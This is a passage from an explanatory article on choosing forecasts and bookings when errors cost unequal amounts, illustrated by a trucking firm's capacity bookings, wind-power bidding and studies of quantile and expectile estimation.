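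This simple formula has made LINEX popular with theorists, but LINEX is awkward for a buyer. The parameter $a$ doesn't correspond to any price, and its value depends on the units. For example, 0.05 per truck becomes 0.000125 per parcel if a truck holds 400 parcels. The exponential also makes the best booking very sensitive to rare, huge demands. At the depot with exponential demand and a mean of 100, the expected loss is infinite for every booking once $a$ reaches 0.01, so there is no best booking at $a = 0.05$. Yen and Yen (2018), in *Testing Forecast Accuracy of Expectiles and Quantiles*, note that LINEX is not a consistent loss for either quantiles or expectiles, so it should not be used to score forecasts of them.

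### When each last-minute truck is dearer than the one before

A more likely contract has a rising price on one side only. Suppose the first last-minute truck still costs 300 more than a booked one, and each further truck costs about 10 more than the last, so a shortfall of $s$ trucks costs $300s + 5s^2$. A shortfall of 10 then costs 3,500 and a shortfall of 40 costs 20,000, compared with 3,000 and 12,000 at a constant premium. Each spare truck still costs 100. Ghosh and colleagues credit Gerchak and Wang (1997) with a model of this type, in which the cost is linear in leftovers and a power function of shortages. *Non-parametric generalised newsvendor model* (2021) describes such losses as unit costs that depend on demand and on the quantity ordered.

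Booking one more truck lets the firm avoid the dearest last-minute truck of the day, which carries a premium of about $300 + 10s$. The firm should therefore stop adding trucks when

$$300\,P(D>Q) + 10\,E[\max(D-Q,0)] = 100\,P(D\le Q).$$

The first term depends on how often shortages occur, as for a quantile, and the second on how large they are, as for an expectile. For the normal depot the solution is about 117.1 trucks, which covers demand on 80% of days. On the other days the average shortfall is 11 trucks, and the most expensive truck in the shortfall carries an average premium of about 411. This gives a critical ratio of 411/(411 + 100) = 0.80. The critical-ratio formula still works with this average premium, but the planner has to know the solution before calculating the ratio.

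The right probability also changes with the uncertainty. The table compares the best bookings under four losses when demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100.

| Loss | Standard deviation 5 | Standard deviation 20 | Standard deviation 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinball, 3:1 | 103.4 | 113.5 | 127.0 |
| Asymmetric squared, 3:1 | 102.2 | 108.7 | 117.5 |
| LINEX, $a = 0.05$ | 100.6 | 110.0 | 140.0 |
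| Premium rising by 10 per truck | 103.6 | 117.1 | 139.2 |

With the rising premium, the best booking covers demand on 77% of days in the quiet week and 84% in the most uncertain one. No fixed quantile or expectile gives the best booking in all three weeks.

A planner can find the best booking without solving the equation by hand. They can draw a few thousand demand values from the predictive distribution, calculate the cost of every plausible booking at each value, and choose the booking with the lowest average cost. This works for any cost function the firm can write down, but the forecaster must provide the whole predictive distribution, or draws from it, instead of a single number.

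### Costs that jump

The quantile rule can still hold when trucks come whole, because a quantile of parcels converts into the same quantile of trucks, just as wind speed converts into energy. If a truck holds 400 parcels and the 0.75-quantile is 45,100 parcels, the planner divides 45,100 by 400 and rounds up to 113 trucks.

A charge that doesn't depend on the size of the shortage does change the rule. Suppose the haulier adds a call-out fee of 1,000 to any last-minute order, whatever its size, on top of the constant premium of 300 per truck. An extra booked truck is now worth slightly more because it may avoid the fee, and the best booking for the normal depot rises from 113.5 to 115.9. The fee matters most where demand is most likely to fall just above the booking, so the best booking depends on the density of demand at that point as well as the probability of exceeding it.

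Some contracts charge nothing for errors within a tolerance and a fixed penalty for any larger error. Gneiting explains that the best forecast is then the midpoint of the interval, twice as wide as the tolerance, that is most likely to contain demand. For normal demand, this is the mean. For exponential demand with a mean of 100 trucks, low values are the most likely, so a tolerance of 10 trucks either way makes the best forecast just 10 trucks. That forecast has only an 18% chance of being within the tolerance, but any other forecast has a lower chance. With demand like this, a firm that wrote such a clause to encourage accuracy would get forecasts of little use for planning.

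Bastianin and colleagues used a stepped scheme to value call-centre forecasts in money. Their hypothetical manager earns a bonus of €10 a day for staffing within 5% of the number of agents needed. The manager loses €2.50 for staffing 5% to 10% too low and €1.25 for staffing 5% to 10% too high, but €10 for an error of more than 20% in either direction. Because the penalties are unequal for moderate errors and equal for extreme ones, no single ratio can describe them.

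Stepped losses also make the computing harder. Sharma and colleagues describe a stepped loss for reserving truck capacity, with thresholds that depend on the sizes of the trucks. They prove that making a set of forecasts add up is NP-hard if the loss counts only how many forecasts have to change, so no known method is guaranteed to be fast on large problems. Trying every possible booking works for a single depot, but a national network has too many combinations.

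### Errors that could ruin the buyer

Minimising the average cost makes sense for a firm that places many similar orders and can survive occasional large losses, but less sense when one error could end the business. Suppose the truck firm has 4,000 in reserve and would fail if it had to pay for more than 40 spare trucks. At the usual booking of 113.5, the firm fails if demand falls below 73.5, which has a probability of 9%. To keep the risk at 1%, it can book no more than 93 trucks. That is below the mean, even though a missing truck still costs three times as much as a spare one. The booking now depends on the size of the reserve and the low end of the demand distribution, not on the critical ratio.

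AI companies face this problem when they buy computing capacity. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that capacity takes a year or two to build or reserve, while his company's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, to an annual rate of about $10 billion. Fortune (2026) reported his reasoning that revenue could pass $1 trillion on that path, but that if he bought $1 trillion of computing a year and revenue came to $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. He would buy less and accept the risk of turning some customers away. He called this a "hellish demand prediction problem". The company can use a moderate surplus for research, so the cost of buying too much is small at first but ruinous beyond some point. An executive facing these costs could sensibly buy much less capacity than his central forecast calls for.

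### Should procurement teams use expectiles?

Expectiles have practical advantages that don't depend on prices. Asymmetric squared loss is as convenient to minimise as ordinary squared error, and the estimates use every observation. *A short note on quantile and expectile estimation in unequal probability samples* compares the median, which depends on where half the data lie, with the mean, which depends on the value of every data point. It cites work in which quantiles calculated from fitted expectiles were more efficient than quantiles estimated directly from the data. Using every observation also makes expectiles sensitive to outliers, so one mistyped order could shift an expectile considerably.

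In finance, an expectile's level sets the ratio of expected gains to expected losses, which answers the usual objection that the level has no simple interpretation in prices. *An Efficient Hybrid Approach of Quantile and Expectile Regression* (2025) credits this interpretation to Bellini and Di Bernardino (2017). Similarly, a firm that books the 0.75-expectile of the number of trucks it needs will have three spare trucks for every missing one, averaged over many days. A manager can understand and check that ratio, but the premium of 300 and the cancellation cost of 100 do not show that three is the right number.

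The 0.75-expectile is exactly right if the premium starts near zero and rises by 30 with each missing truck, while the loss on spare trucks starts near zero and rises by 10 with each one. The tenth missing truck then costs about 300 extra and the twentieth about 600. The level is the first rate of increase divided by the sum of the two, 30/(30 + 10). Few hauliers charge almost nothing extra for the first truck, so this interpretation is seldom useful.

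Mistakenly using the critical ratio as an expectile level does little harm when the costs are moderately unequal. At the original constant prices, booking 108.7 trucks instead of 113.5 raises the expected cost of errors by 3%. But if a missing truck cost 19 times as much as a spare one, the 0.95-expectile would be 122.8 trucks and the 0.95-quantile 132.9, and the mistake would raise the expected cost by 17%. The firm would also run short on 13% of days instead of the intended 5%.

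A firm can benefit from the statistical advantages of expectiles without booking one, because it can estimate expectiles and convert them to quantiles. Janczura did this for hourly electricity prices in the German day-ahead market, combining forecasts from five models by expectile regression and testing them on 2019 and 2020. After conversion, her forecasts had significantly lower pinball loss than the other methods at between 33 and 86 of the percentiles, depending on the method compared. She recommends first transforming the prices to stabilize their variance. This evidence comes from one market and concerns prices rather than demand, but it suggests that how to estimate a forecast and which number to book are separate choices. A firm that pays a constant premium per truck should still book the quantile. If the premium rises, the firm gains more by putting its actual prices into the cost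 calculation than by looking for an expectile level that approximates them.

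## What if the last-minute price is uncertain, or there are several chances to buy?

So far we have assumed that the truck firm knows in advance what a last-minute truck will cost. In practice it finds out on the day, and the price tends to be highest when other firms are short of trucks too. If the firm's busiest days are also busy for other shippers, it buys its extra trucks when they are most expensive, so the average last-minute price understates what a shortage costs.

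To allow for this, let $S$ be the last-minute price, which may now vary with demand. One more booked truck returns $S$ if demand $D$ exceeds the booking $Q$, and the refund of 400 if not. As before, the firm should stop adding trucks when this average return has fallen to the advance price of 500:

$$500 = E[S\,\mathbf{1}_{D>Q}] + 400\,P(D\le Q).$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}_{D>Q}$ equals 1 when demand exceeds the booking and 0 otherwise, so only the prices on days of shortage count. If $S$ is always 800, the condition becomes $500 = 800(1-F(Q)) + 400F(Q)$, and $F(Q)$ is 0.75, the critical ratio. If $S$ varies, write $\bar S$ for its average over the days when demand exceeds the booking. Then

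$$F(Q) = \frac{\bar S-500}{\bar S-400},$$

which is the critical ratio with $\bar S$ in place of the fixed price.

Price uncertainty alone does not change how many trucks the firm should book. If the last-minute price is equally likely to be 600 or 1,000, however busy the day, $\bar S$ is 800 and the firm should still book 113.5 trucks. Zugno, Jónsson and Pinson (2013), in *Trading wind energy on the basis of probabilistic forecasts*, prove that a wind farm can likewise replace uncertain penalties with their expected values when prices are independent of its output.

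Now suppose the last-minute price is 800 plus 10 for each truck by which demand exceeds 100, and falls by the same amount for each truck below 100. Demand is normal with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so the average price is still 800. With $z=(Q-100)/20$, the condition becomes

$$\Phi(z) = 0.75 + 0.5\,\varphi(z).$$

The solution is $z = 1.084$, which means booking about 121.7 trucks. This covers demand on 86% of days. On the remaining days, the average last-minute price is about 1,120. With a booking of 113.5 trucks, chosen as if the price were fixed at 800, errors would cost about 3,540, compared with 3,290 for the best booking.

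The correlation can also make a smaller booking better. If a firm is busiest when other shippers are quiet, the last-minute price might fall by 5 for each extra truck it needs, and it should then book only about 108.

A planner can find the right booking from records of demand and last-minute prices. In this example, the price averaged 1,054 on days when demand exceeded 113.5 trucks. With that price, the formula gives a ratio of 0.847 and a booking of 120.5 trucks. Repeating the step with 120.5 as the new cutoff gives 121.5. The average should give each day equal weight, because an average over invoices gives more weight to the days with the largest shortages, when prices were highest, and would make the firm book too many trucks.

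### Buying in stages

Many buyers can order early, order again when they know more, and make an emergency purchase to cover any remaining shortfall. Suppose again that the price on the day is fixed at 800 and the refund is 400, but that the firm can also book trucks the day before at 560, when it knows exactly how many it needs.

Each truck the firm fails to book a week ahead now costs only 60 extra, because the firm can buy it the next week for 560 instead of paying 800 on the day. A spare truck still costs 100. The critical ratio is 60/160 = 0.375, so the early booking with the lowest expected cost is 93.6 trucks, below the mean. The expected cost of errors falls from 2,540 to about 1,210.

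The later forecast is usually better but still imperfect, so the second order needs its own quantile. Buying a truck the day before saves 240 if the firm needs it and loses 160 if it does not.

| Order | Price | $c_u$ | $c_o$ | Critical ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A week ahead, if demand will be known the day before | 500 | 60 | 100 | 0.375 |
| The day before, if demand is still uncertain | 560 | 240 | 160 | 0.60 |

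If the day-before forecast has a standard deviation of 12 trucks instead of 20, the firm should top up its booking to the 0.60 quantile of the new predictive distribution, about three trucks above the new mean. If it has already booked more than that, it should buy nothing.

The early order is harder to calculate because the value of an early truck depends on what the firm does later. If the forecast rises and the firm tops up, each early truck saves 60. If the forecast falls and the firm buys nothing more, an early truck saves 300 when demand still exceeds the booking and loses 100 when it does not. Averaging over the possible later forecasts gives a best early booking of about 106 trucks, with an expected error cost of about 2,200. The best early booking lies between 93.6 and 113.5 trucks, and it falls as the firm expects to learn more before its second chance to buy. If the later forecast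 were no better than the first, the firm would book 113.5 trucks at the start and never buy at 560.

A firm that forecasts by the week and again by the day, as Amazon does for its deliveries, may need a different quantile level for each forecast. The earlier forecast may be lower even though expected demand is no lower.

Cheap cancellation has the opposite effect. If the firm knows its demand the day before and can still cancel early bookings for a refund of 480, a spare truck costs only 20. The ratio is 60/80 = 0.75, and the early booking rises back to 113.5.

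Waiting can also save money because prices move, even if the buyer learns nothing about demand. *Optimal Dynamic Procurement Policies for a Storable Commodity with Lévy Prices* (2014) compares a manager who makes a single newsvendor purchase with one who buys repeatedly at a changing spot price. The two do about equally well when the price hardly fluctuates, but the advantage of repeated buying grows rapidly with volatility. This result comes from a model, not a firm's purchase records, and it concerns a commodity that the buyer can store. The truck firm can't buy cheap truck-days in March and use them in December, so it gains from waiting mainly through better information.

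### Selling wind power a day ahead

Electricity markets provide better evidence than freight because they publish their prices. A wind farm offers its output for each period of the next day before it knows how hard the wind will blow. After delivery, the grid operator settles the imbalance, the difference between what the farm sold and what it produced. In between, the farm can revise its position on an intraday market, although *Data-Driven Stochastic Optimal Control for Intraday Electricity Trading by Renewable Producers* (2026) notes that prices there are volatile and counterparties can be hard to find.

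Under a two-price system, a farm that sold too much buys the missing energy at one price, and a farm that sold too little sells its surplus at a lower price. This is the truck firm's problem with output in place of demand. The underage cost, $c_u$, is the day-ahead price minus the surplus price, and the overage cost, $c_o$, is the price of missing energy minus the day-ahead price. The best offer is again the quantile of output at the critical ratio.

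Dent, Bialek and Hobbs, in *Opportunity Cost Bidding by Wind Generators in Forward Markets*, estimated these costs for Great Britain. In 2008, missing energy cost about 1.2 times the forward price on average, a loss of 0.2 of that price per unit. Surplus energy earned about 0.7 times the forward price, a loss of 0.3. The best offer was therefore the 0.60 quantile of the wind forecast. In 2004, the penalty for missing energy was about 0.4, which lowers the best quantile to 0.43 if the surplus loss is still 0.3. A trader who still used the 2004 quantile in 2008 would have offered too little, even with a good wind forecast.

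Offering the right quantile instead of the mean gained little at the 2008 prices. In one of their examples, output is normally distributed with a mean of 50% of capacity and a standard deviation of 12.5%. With the 2008 penalties, the gain in that example is only about 0.2% of revenue. They found that the gain became very large when the expected price of missing energy was very high.

They also let the penalties depend on the wind. When one farm produces less than expected, others nearby probably do too, and the operator has to call on more expensive power stations. Like the truck firm, the farm is then short when everyone is short, which favours a smaller offer. But when every farm produces too much, the price of surplus energy falls, which favours a larger offer. If the cost of conventional power rises more steeply as the system uses more of it, the first effect is stronger and the best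 offer falls.

The idea of bidding a quantile was already established by then. According to Wen and Pinson's *Value-oriented forecast reconciliation for renewables in electricity markets* (2025), two earlier studies estimated the best offer directly, using long-term average penalties: Bremnes's *Probabilistic wind power forecasts using local quantile regression* (2004) and Pinson, Chevallier and Kariniotakis's *Trading Wind Generation From Short-Term Probabilistic Forecasts of Wind Power* (2007). The 2007 paper concludes that a producer can raise revenue further by using predictive distributions as well as by improving its point forecasts.

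Giebel and Denhard (2017), in *Short-Term Wind Power Forecasting*, report a Norwegian test in which Bremnes's method raised revenue from about 75–79% of what a perfect forecast would earn to about 79–86%. The baseline used forecasts from the HIRLAM weather model without quantile regression, so some of the gain may have come from better wind forecasts rather than a better choice of quantile.

Zugno and colleagues simulated a small wind producer in eastern Denmark from March to December 2008, using forecasts of both the wind and the penalties. Under the market's rules at the time, a producer paid a penalty only if its error added to the system's imbalance, so in any hour at most one direction of error was penalized, and the producer didn't know which in advance. The researchers multiplied the expected size of each penalty by the probability that it would apply, and used the results to choose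 which quantile of the wind forecast to offer.

This cut imbalance costs by 11% compared with offering the point forecast. Imbalance costs were only about 4% of revenue, so revenue rose by 0.5%. The strategy also led to some large losses. When the forecasts strongly favoured one direction, the best quantile moved close to 0 or 1, and the farm offered almost nothing or almost its full capacity. If that direction was wrong, the farm paid a penalty on a large amount of energy.

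Keeping the offer near the point forecast worked better. A limit of 10% either way cut imbalance costs by about 15%, and a limit of 20% cut them by almost 25%. In theory the unrestricted quantile should earn the most, but only if the forecast probabilities and prices are right. All these savings may be too high, because the study had to use forecasts of the system's direction made an hour ahead, which a day-ahead trader would not have. It also left out the intraday market because little energy was traded there.

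### When one price settles every error

Several European markets have recently moved to a single imbalance price, which applies to surplus and missing energy alike. In the truck example, this would mean that the firm could buy or resell trucks on the day at the same price $S$. An extra booking would then return $S$ whether or not the firm needed the truck, and the condition would become

$$500 = E[S].$$

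The expected gain from booking one more truck no longer depends on how many are already booked. If the expected price is above 500, the firm should book as many trucks as it can and resell the spare ones. If it is below 500, the firm should book none. The best booking is therefore not a quantile of demand, and a demand forecast is useful only to the extent that it helps predict the price. Dent and colleagues derive the same result for wind farms.

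Heiser, Kazempour and Pourahmadi (2026), in *When and How Should a Power Trader Engage in Arbitrage?*, examined how to trade under this rule. In western Denmark, the day-ahead price was typically above the imbalance price, by a median of €16.7 per MWh. But the imbalance price sometimes rose so high that on average it was €3.3 per MWh above the day-ahead price. A buyer who always waited would have saved money in most periods but paid more overall than one who bought day-ahead.

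Their method predicts which price will be higher. If confidence in the prediction is too low, it offers the wind forecast unchanged. Otherwise it offers more or less than the forecast, by an amount that depends on market conditions and the trader's tolerance for risk. They tested it on data from April 2025 to February 2026 for a 7.2 MW Danish wind farm with an electrolyser, a machine that uses electricity to make hydrogen and can absorb surplus power.

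The method's average profit was 7% higher than from always offering the forecast. It departed from the forecast in 39% of hours and chose the right direction only about half the time, but it made money because it gained about €213 an hour when it was right and lost about €133 when it was wrong. In the worst 5% of hours, its average profit was 19% lower than from offering the forecast. Offering the maximum or minimum whenever the prediction was confident earned slightly more on average, but with far worse losses.

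The 7% is probably optimistic, because the test assumed the electrolyser's operator knew the imbalance price and the wind output in advance. The method also did badly when market conditions had changed since the training period. In one test week, the profit of the same wind farm without an electrolyser fell by about 100%.

A large seller cannot make unlimited bets, because its own imbalance moves the price. Browell, van der Meer and colleagues (2025), in *The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024*, built this effect into a live contest. Teams made daily offers for a British portfolio of wind and solar farms with a capacity of about 3.6 GW, from February to May 2024. The organisers used real market prices but lowered each team's imbalance price by £0.07 for every MWh of its surplus, and raised it by the same amount for every MWh it was missing. Expected revenue is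 then highest at

$$x = E[y] - \frac{E[\pi_S-\pi_D]}{0.14},$$

where $x$ is the energy sold a day ahead, $y$ the output, $\pi_S$ the imbalance price before the adjustment and $\pi_D$ the day-ahead price. The cost of an imbalance now grows with its square, so the best offer starts from the mean, not from a quantile. If the seller expects the imbalance price to be £7 higher than the day-ahead price, it should sell 50 MWh less than its expected output.

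Most teams gained little by offering something other than their median forecast. Only three earned over £500,000 more than the median would have earned them, and no other team gained more than £150,000. For comparison, £500,000 is roughly 0.6% of the winner's revenue of about £88.8 million. Browell and colleagues estimate that a 10% improvement in forecasts would be worth about as much. The second-placed team mostly offered its median, and its forecasts came from an unusual AI weather model. Many of the teams that did bid strategically sold more energy than the portfolio produced, which was risky because buying back the difference is very expensive when the whole system is short. The contest did not include intraday trading, so its results are little evidence of the value of a second chance to trade.

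Operators who schedule power stations for an uncertain load also face unequal costs. *Application-Driven Learning* (Dias Garcia, Street and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2019 report by California's grid operator, which describes "routine upward biasing" of the hour-ahead and 15-minute-ahead load forecasts. Staff also start extra gas-fired units before the evening peak. Dias Garcia and colleagues criticise such adjustments because they follow no published method, so companies trading in the market cannot take them into account.

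## How is such a forecast estimated from data?

So far the truck firm's planner has had a ready-made predictive distribution. A real firm has only records of past demand and of the factors that helped predict it, such as orders already taken, the day of the week or the weather. It can use those records to choose a booking by correcting an ordinary forecast, fitting the required quantile directly, estimating the whole distribution, or training the forecasting model on the cost of the resulting decisions.

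### Correcting an ordinary forecast

The simplest method keeps the existing forecast and adds a margin based on its past errors. Suppose the firm forecasts mean demand each week, and over ten weeks demand minus forecast was −30, −18, −12, −7, −2, 3, 8, 14, 21 and 33 trucks. The table shows what the firm would have lost to errors, at 300 per truck short and 100 per truck spare, if it had added the same margin to every forecast.

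| Margin added (trucks) | Average error cost per week |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,060 |
| 3 | 2,760 |
| 8 | 2,460 |
| 14 | 2,340 |
| 21 | 2,480 |
| 33 | 3,200 |

Between 8 and 14, one more truck would have cost 100 in each of the seven weeks when the firm had enough and saved 300 in each of the other three, a net saving of 200. Above 14, it would have cost 100 in each of eight weeks and saved 300 in each of two, a net loss of 200. The cost is therefore lowest at 14, the smallest error such that at least 75% of the errors are no larger. This is the 0.75-quantile of the sample. Minimising pinball loss finds it without sorting the errors or assuming a particular shape for the demand distribution.

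If next week's forecast is 120, the firm should book 134. This assumes that next week's error will resemble past errors. If busy weeks are less predictable than quiet ones, the firm can divide each error by that week's forecast, or by an estimate of the error's standard deviation that week, then calculate the margin from these scaled errors and multiply it by the same quantity for next week. The errors must also come from forecasts made before demand was known. A model fits its training data better than it predicts new data, so errors from the training period give too small a margin.

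When prices change, the firm only has to pick a different error. If the haulier stopped giving refunds, the critical ratio would fall to 0.375 and the margin would become the fourth error, −7. Hernández-Orallo recommends this kind of shift when the asymmetry changes often. His examples also show why a firm should compare forecasts after correcting them. Models A, B and C predict the same ten values. If each unit of under-forecast costs 4 and each unit of over-forecast costs 1, their total costs are 25.3, 24.9 and 15.3, so C looks best by far. When the best constant is added to each model's predictions, the costs become 18.0, 14.6 and 15.3, and B has the lowest. With only ten values, a firm would need fresh data to confirm that ranking.

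### Fitting the quantile directly

Quantile regression, which Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced in 1978, lets the margin depend on circumstances. Suppose $x_i$ is the number of orders on the books a week before day $i$, and $D_i$ is the number of trucks needed that day. Ordinary regression chooses the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. Quantile regression chooses the line with the smallest total pinball loss:

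$$\min_{a,b}\ \sum_i \rho_\tau(D_i - a - b x_i), \qquad \rho_\tau(e) = \begin{cases}\tau e & \text{if } e \ge 0,\\ (1-\tau)|e| & \text{if } e < 0.\end{cases}$$

With $\tau = 0.75$, about three-quarters of the past days lie on or below the line. If demand is less predictable when the order book is full, the line for the 0.75-quantile rises more steeply than the line for the median, so the margin grows with the order book. The method assumes that the quantile follows the chosen formula, here a straight line, but it does not assume that demand is normally distributed.

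According to *OMGPT* (2025), Ban and Rudin proposed this method in 2019 for newsvendor problems with predictors, in work that included nurse staffing. A firm with dozens of possible predictors and few past days of data can easily fit its regression to noise. To prevent this, *Variable Selection for Feature-Based Newsvendor* (2026) caps the number of predictors the regression may use.

Neural networks can minimise the same loss. *Neural Multi-Quantile Forecasting for Optimal Inventory Management* (Garza Ramírez, 2021) compared a neural network with linear quantile regression on daily sales of 10,000 products from El Globo, a Mexican bakery chain, forecasting a week ahead for 53 weeks. The network's pinball loss was 3% to 5% lower at the 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 quantiles but slightly higher at 0.9, so linear regression was at least as good for a bakery with a high critical ratio. Both methods covered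 sales about as often as they should. At the 0.9 quantile, linear regression covered 89.2% of outcomes and the network covered 90.4%.

A firm that wants an expectile can use asymmetric least squares, which is ordinary regression repeated with changing weights. For the ten errors above, the 0.75-expectile takes two steps:

1. Start from the mean, which is 1. Give the five errors above it a weight of 3 and the five below it a weight of 1. The weighted average is 8.4.
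2. Only three errors are above 8.4, so give those a weight of 3 and the other seven a weight of 1. The new average is 9.1.

The same three errors are above 9.1, so the weights no longer change and 9.1 is the expectile. If the forecast uses predictors, each step is a weighted regression instead of a weighted average.

### Correcting or refitting: a test on leased cars

Dress, Lessmann and von Mettenheim (2017), in *Residual Value Forecasting Using Asymmetric Cost Functions*, tested whether it is better to account for unequal error costs when fitting the model or to adjust the forecast afterwards. A company that leases cars has to predict what each car will sell for when it is returned. If the prediction is too high, the monthly rate will be too low to cover the car's loss of value. If the prediction is too low, the rate will be higher and may put customers off. The researchers assumed that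 this second error was less costly.

The study used records of 150,000 cars that a German manufacturer had resold, mostly after 2010, and kept 30% of them for testing. It scored each method by asymmetric squared loss, the loss that expectiles minimise, at ten ratios between the costs of under- and over-forecasting. The benchmark was a weighted average of many models, with weights chosen to minimise ordinary squared error. The simple correction reduced all the benchmark's forecasts by the same percentage, which was chosen on separate data. The most thorough method added models trained on asymmetric losses and chose the weights to minimise asymmetric loss.

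| Cost of predicting too high, relative to too low | Benchmark loss | After a percentage markdown | Asymmetry included throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44.60 | 41.35 | 40.98 |
| 5 | 37.27 | 27.55 | 26.94 |
| 10 | 34.82 | 20.24 | 19.68 |

At a ratio of two, the full method cut the loss by 8%, and at ten by more than 40%. It was only 1% to 3% better than the markdown. The choice of model mattered more. At a ratio of two, the best nonlinear model had a 20% lower loss than the best linear model when both used a markdown. These figures are reductions in a score based on assumed cost ratios, not savings in euros. Even so, they suggest that a firm with a good ordinary forecast should try marking it down first, and rebuild the model only if it makes enough forecasts for a 1% to 3% improvement to matter.

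### Estimating the whole distribution

A firm can also estimate a full predictive distribution. It can predict the mean and standard deviation and assume a standard shape, such as the normal, or it can fit many quantiles and interpolate between them. The firm can then find the best forecast for any critical ratio, or calculate the expected cost of a booking under a rising premium or a call-out fee. But it has to estimate the whole distribution accurately, including parts that a single quantile regression could ignore.

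*Distribution-Free Multi-Horizon Forecasting and Vending System*, by Quenneville-Bélair, Wolff and colleagues, describes how Amazon switched between these approaches. Amazon's buyers need quantiles at or above the median, while staff deciding whether to mark a product down use the 0.1 quantile or lower. The old system predicted the 0.5 and 0.9 quantiles with a neural network and fitted a right-skewed gamma curve through them. The new one predicts nine quantiles from 0.005 to 0.995, joins them with straight lines, and assumes exponential tails beyond the outermost ones.

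In a test on millions of products over a year, the new system's pinball loss was about 2% lower at the 0.735-quantile, 0.3% lower at 0.95, 13% lower at 0.995 and 24% lower at 0.998. The gamma curve was good enough for ordinary critical ratios, such as 0.75, but poor for extreme ones.

### Training on the cost of the decision

For the truck firm, pinball loss is the actual cost of an error, so quantile regression already trains the forecast on the decision. This is harder when the forecast feeds a complicated plan, such as a schedule for power stations. Dias Garcia and colleagues, who criticised grid operators for raising load forecasts by hand, proposed calculating the adjustment from costs. Their method has five steps:

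1. Choose coefficients for the forecasting formula.
2. Forecast demand for every past period.
3. Run the usual planning program on each forecast.
4. Calculate what each plan would have cost, given the demand that occurred.
5. Change the coefficients and repeat until the average cost stops falling.

In the smallest example, generating a unit of power costs 10, each unit of unmet demand costs 100, and demand is equally likely to be 0 or 2. Planning for the mean of 1 costs 60 on average. The method produces a forecast of 2, which costs 20. The quantile rule gives the same answer, since the critical ratio is 90/(90 + 10) = 0.9.

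They then simulated demand on three standard test networks, training on 1,000 periods and testing on another 10,000. The benchmark used a least-squares demand forecast and held reserve capacity of 1.96 standard deviations of the forecast error in each direction, regardless of costs. Training both the demand forecast and the reserves to minimize cost saved 4.0% on the 24-node network, 4.7% on the 118-node network and 11.4% on the 300-node network. Training only the reserves and keeping the least-squares forecast saved 3.9%, 4.3% and 4.8%. On the two smaller networks, nearly all of the gain came from replacing a reserve rule that ignored costs, much as the markdown gave most of the gain for leased cars.

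The method needs plenty of data and computing. With about 50 to 120 periods of training data, the fully trained version fitted noise and its costs varied widely. It beat the benchmark reliably only with more than about 150 periods. On a simulated network of 3,000 nodes, it saved 5% after four hours of computing and 13% after twelve.

Training a forecasting model on the cost of the resulting plan may be impractical when a single plan takes days to calculate. In *How to predict and optimise with asymmetric error metrics*, Abolghasemi and Bean (2022) studied a contest run by the IEEE Computational Intelligence Society and Monash University. Entrants forecast the power use of six buildings and the output of six solar installations for every 15 minutes of a month. They then scheduled classes and batteries to minimise an electricity bill that included a charge on the square of the month's peak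 load. Abolghasemi and Bean allowed the solver up to 168 hours for each forecast, so they looked for a simple correction instead of training on the bill.

One study ran eight forecasts and the actual load through the same scheduler. Across the nine runs, the bill had a correlation of 0.80 with the average under-forecast and only 0.08 with the average over-forecast. It seems plausible that under-forecasting is costlier, because a low forecast for a busy period can lead the scheduler to put more classes there and raise the monthly peak, but the evidence is thin. Seven of the eight forecasts erred mostly low and had very small over-forecasts, so the effect of erring high was hard to measure. The bills ranged from $34,216 to $35,464, a difference of under 4%, while the solver's schedules could have been up to about 10% from the best possible, so some of the difference may come from the solver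 rather than the forecasts.

A second test by Abolghasemi and Bean gave the opposite result. The bill was $36,338 when they raised the actual values by 50% and $34,204 when they lowered them by 50%. They noted that real forecasts do not err by a constant percentage. They proposed correcting low forecasts upwards but did not measure how much this would save.

The methods make different assumptions and need different work when a contract changes. The last column covers the case where the haulier stops giving refunds.

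| Method | Main assumption | Work needed after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Correct an ordinary forecast | future errors resemble past ones | pick a different past error |
| Fit the quantile directly | the quantile follows the chosen formula | refit at 0.375 |
| Estimate the whole distribution | the whole shape is right, including the tails | read off a different quantile |
| Train on decision cost | the cost model matches what the firm will pay | retrain with the new prices |

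### What goes wrong in practice

The first problem is a shortage of data at extreme ratios. In 200 days of records, about 50 days lie above the 0.75-quantile but only two above the 0.99-quantile. If demand is independent from day to day and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 trucks, the standard error of the estimated quantile is about 1.9 trucks at 0.75 and 5.3 at 0.99. A firm can pool records from similar depots, after scaling for their size, or assume a shape for the tail, as Amazon does. Neither method adds information about this depot's own days of highest demand.

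Quantiles that the firm fits separately can also cross. Suppose the fitted 0.75-quantile is 10 trucks plus 1.1 per order, and the 0.9-quantile is 25 trucks plus 1 per order. Above 150 orders, the fitted 0.9-quantile is lower than the 0.75-quantile, which is impossible for true quantiles. Some neural networks avoid this by predicting nonnegative gaps between quantiles. Quenneville-Bélair and colleagues found that sorting the outputs was enough. Crossing does not directly harm a firm that uses only one ratio, but it is a sign that the estimates are poor in that range.

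A quantile forecast is calibrated if the share of days on which demand stays at or below it matches its level. Calibration drifts when customers or routes change, so the firm should check this share regularly. It can also adjust the margin daily, adding three trucks after a day with a shortage and removing one after a day without. The margin stops drifting when shortages occur on one day in four, because the increases and decreases then balance. *OMGPT* describes an algorithm of this kind by Ding and colleagues, with steps that shrink over time. With constant steps, the margin never settles completely but keeps responding to change.

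Sales records omit unmet demand, and this fault is the hardest to notice. Suppose the truck firm books 100 trucks a day, can't hire more at the last minute, and turns away the loads it can't carry. If demand follows the five-value distribution from 80 to 120, the firm records 100 trucks on 70% of days and never more. Its records then have a mean of 96 instead of 100 and a 0.75-quantile of 100 instead of 110.

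Quantiles are less vulnerable to this than the mean. If the firm had booked at least 110 trucks, the 0.75-quantile of its records would be correct, even though it would have turned away loads on the busiest days. If it had booked fewer, the 0.75-quantile of its records would equal the number of trucks booked. This is dangerous for a shop that bases its orders on its own recent sales, because one estimate that is too low by chance caps all later sales records, and the orders cannot rise again.

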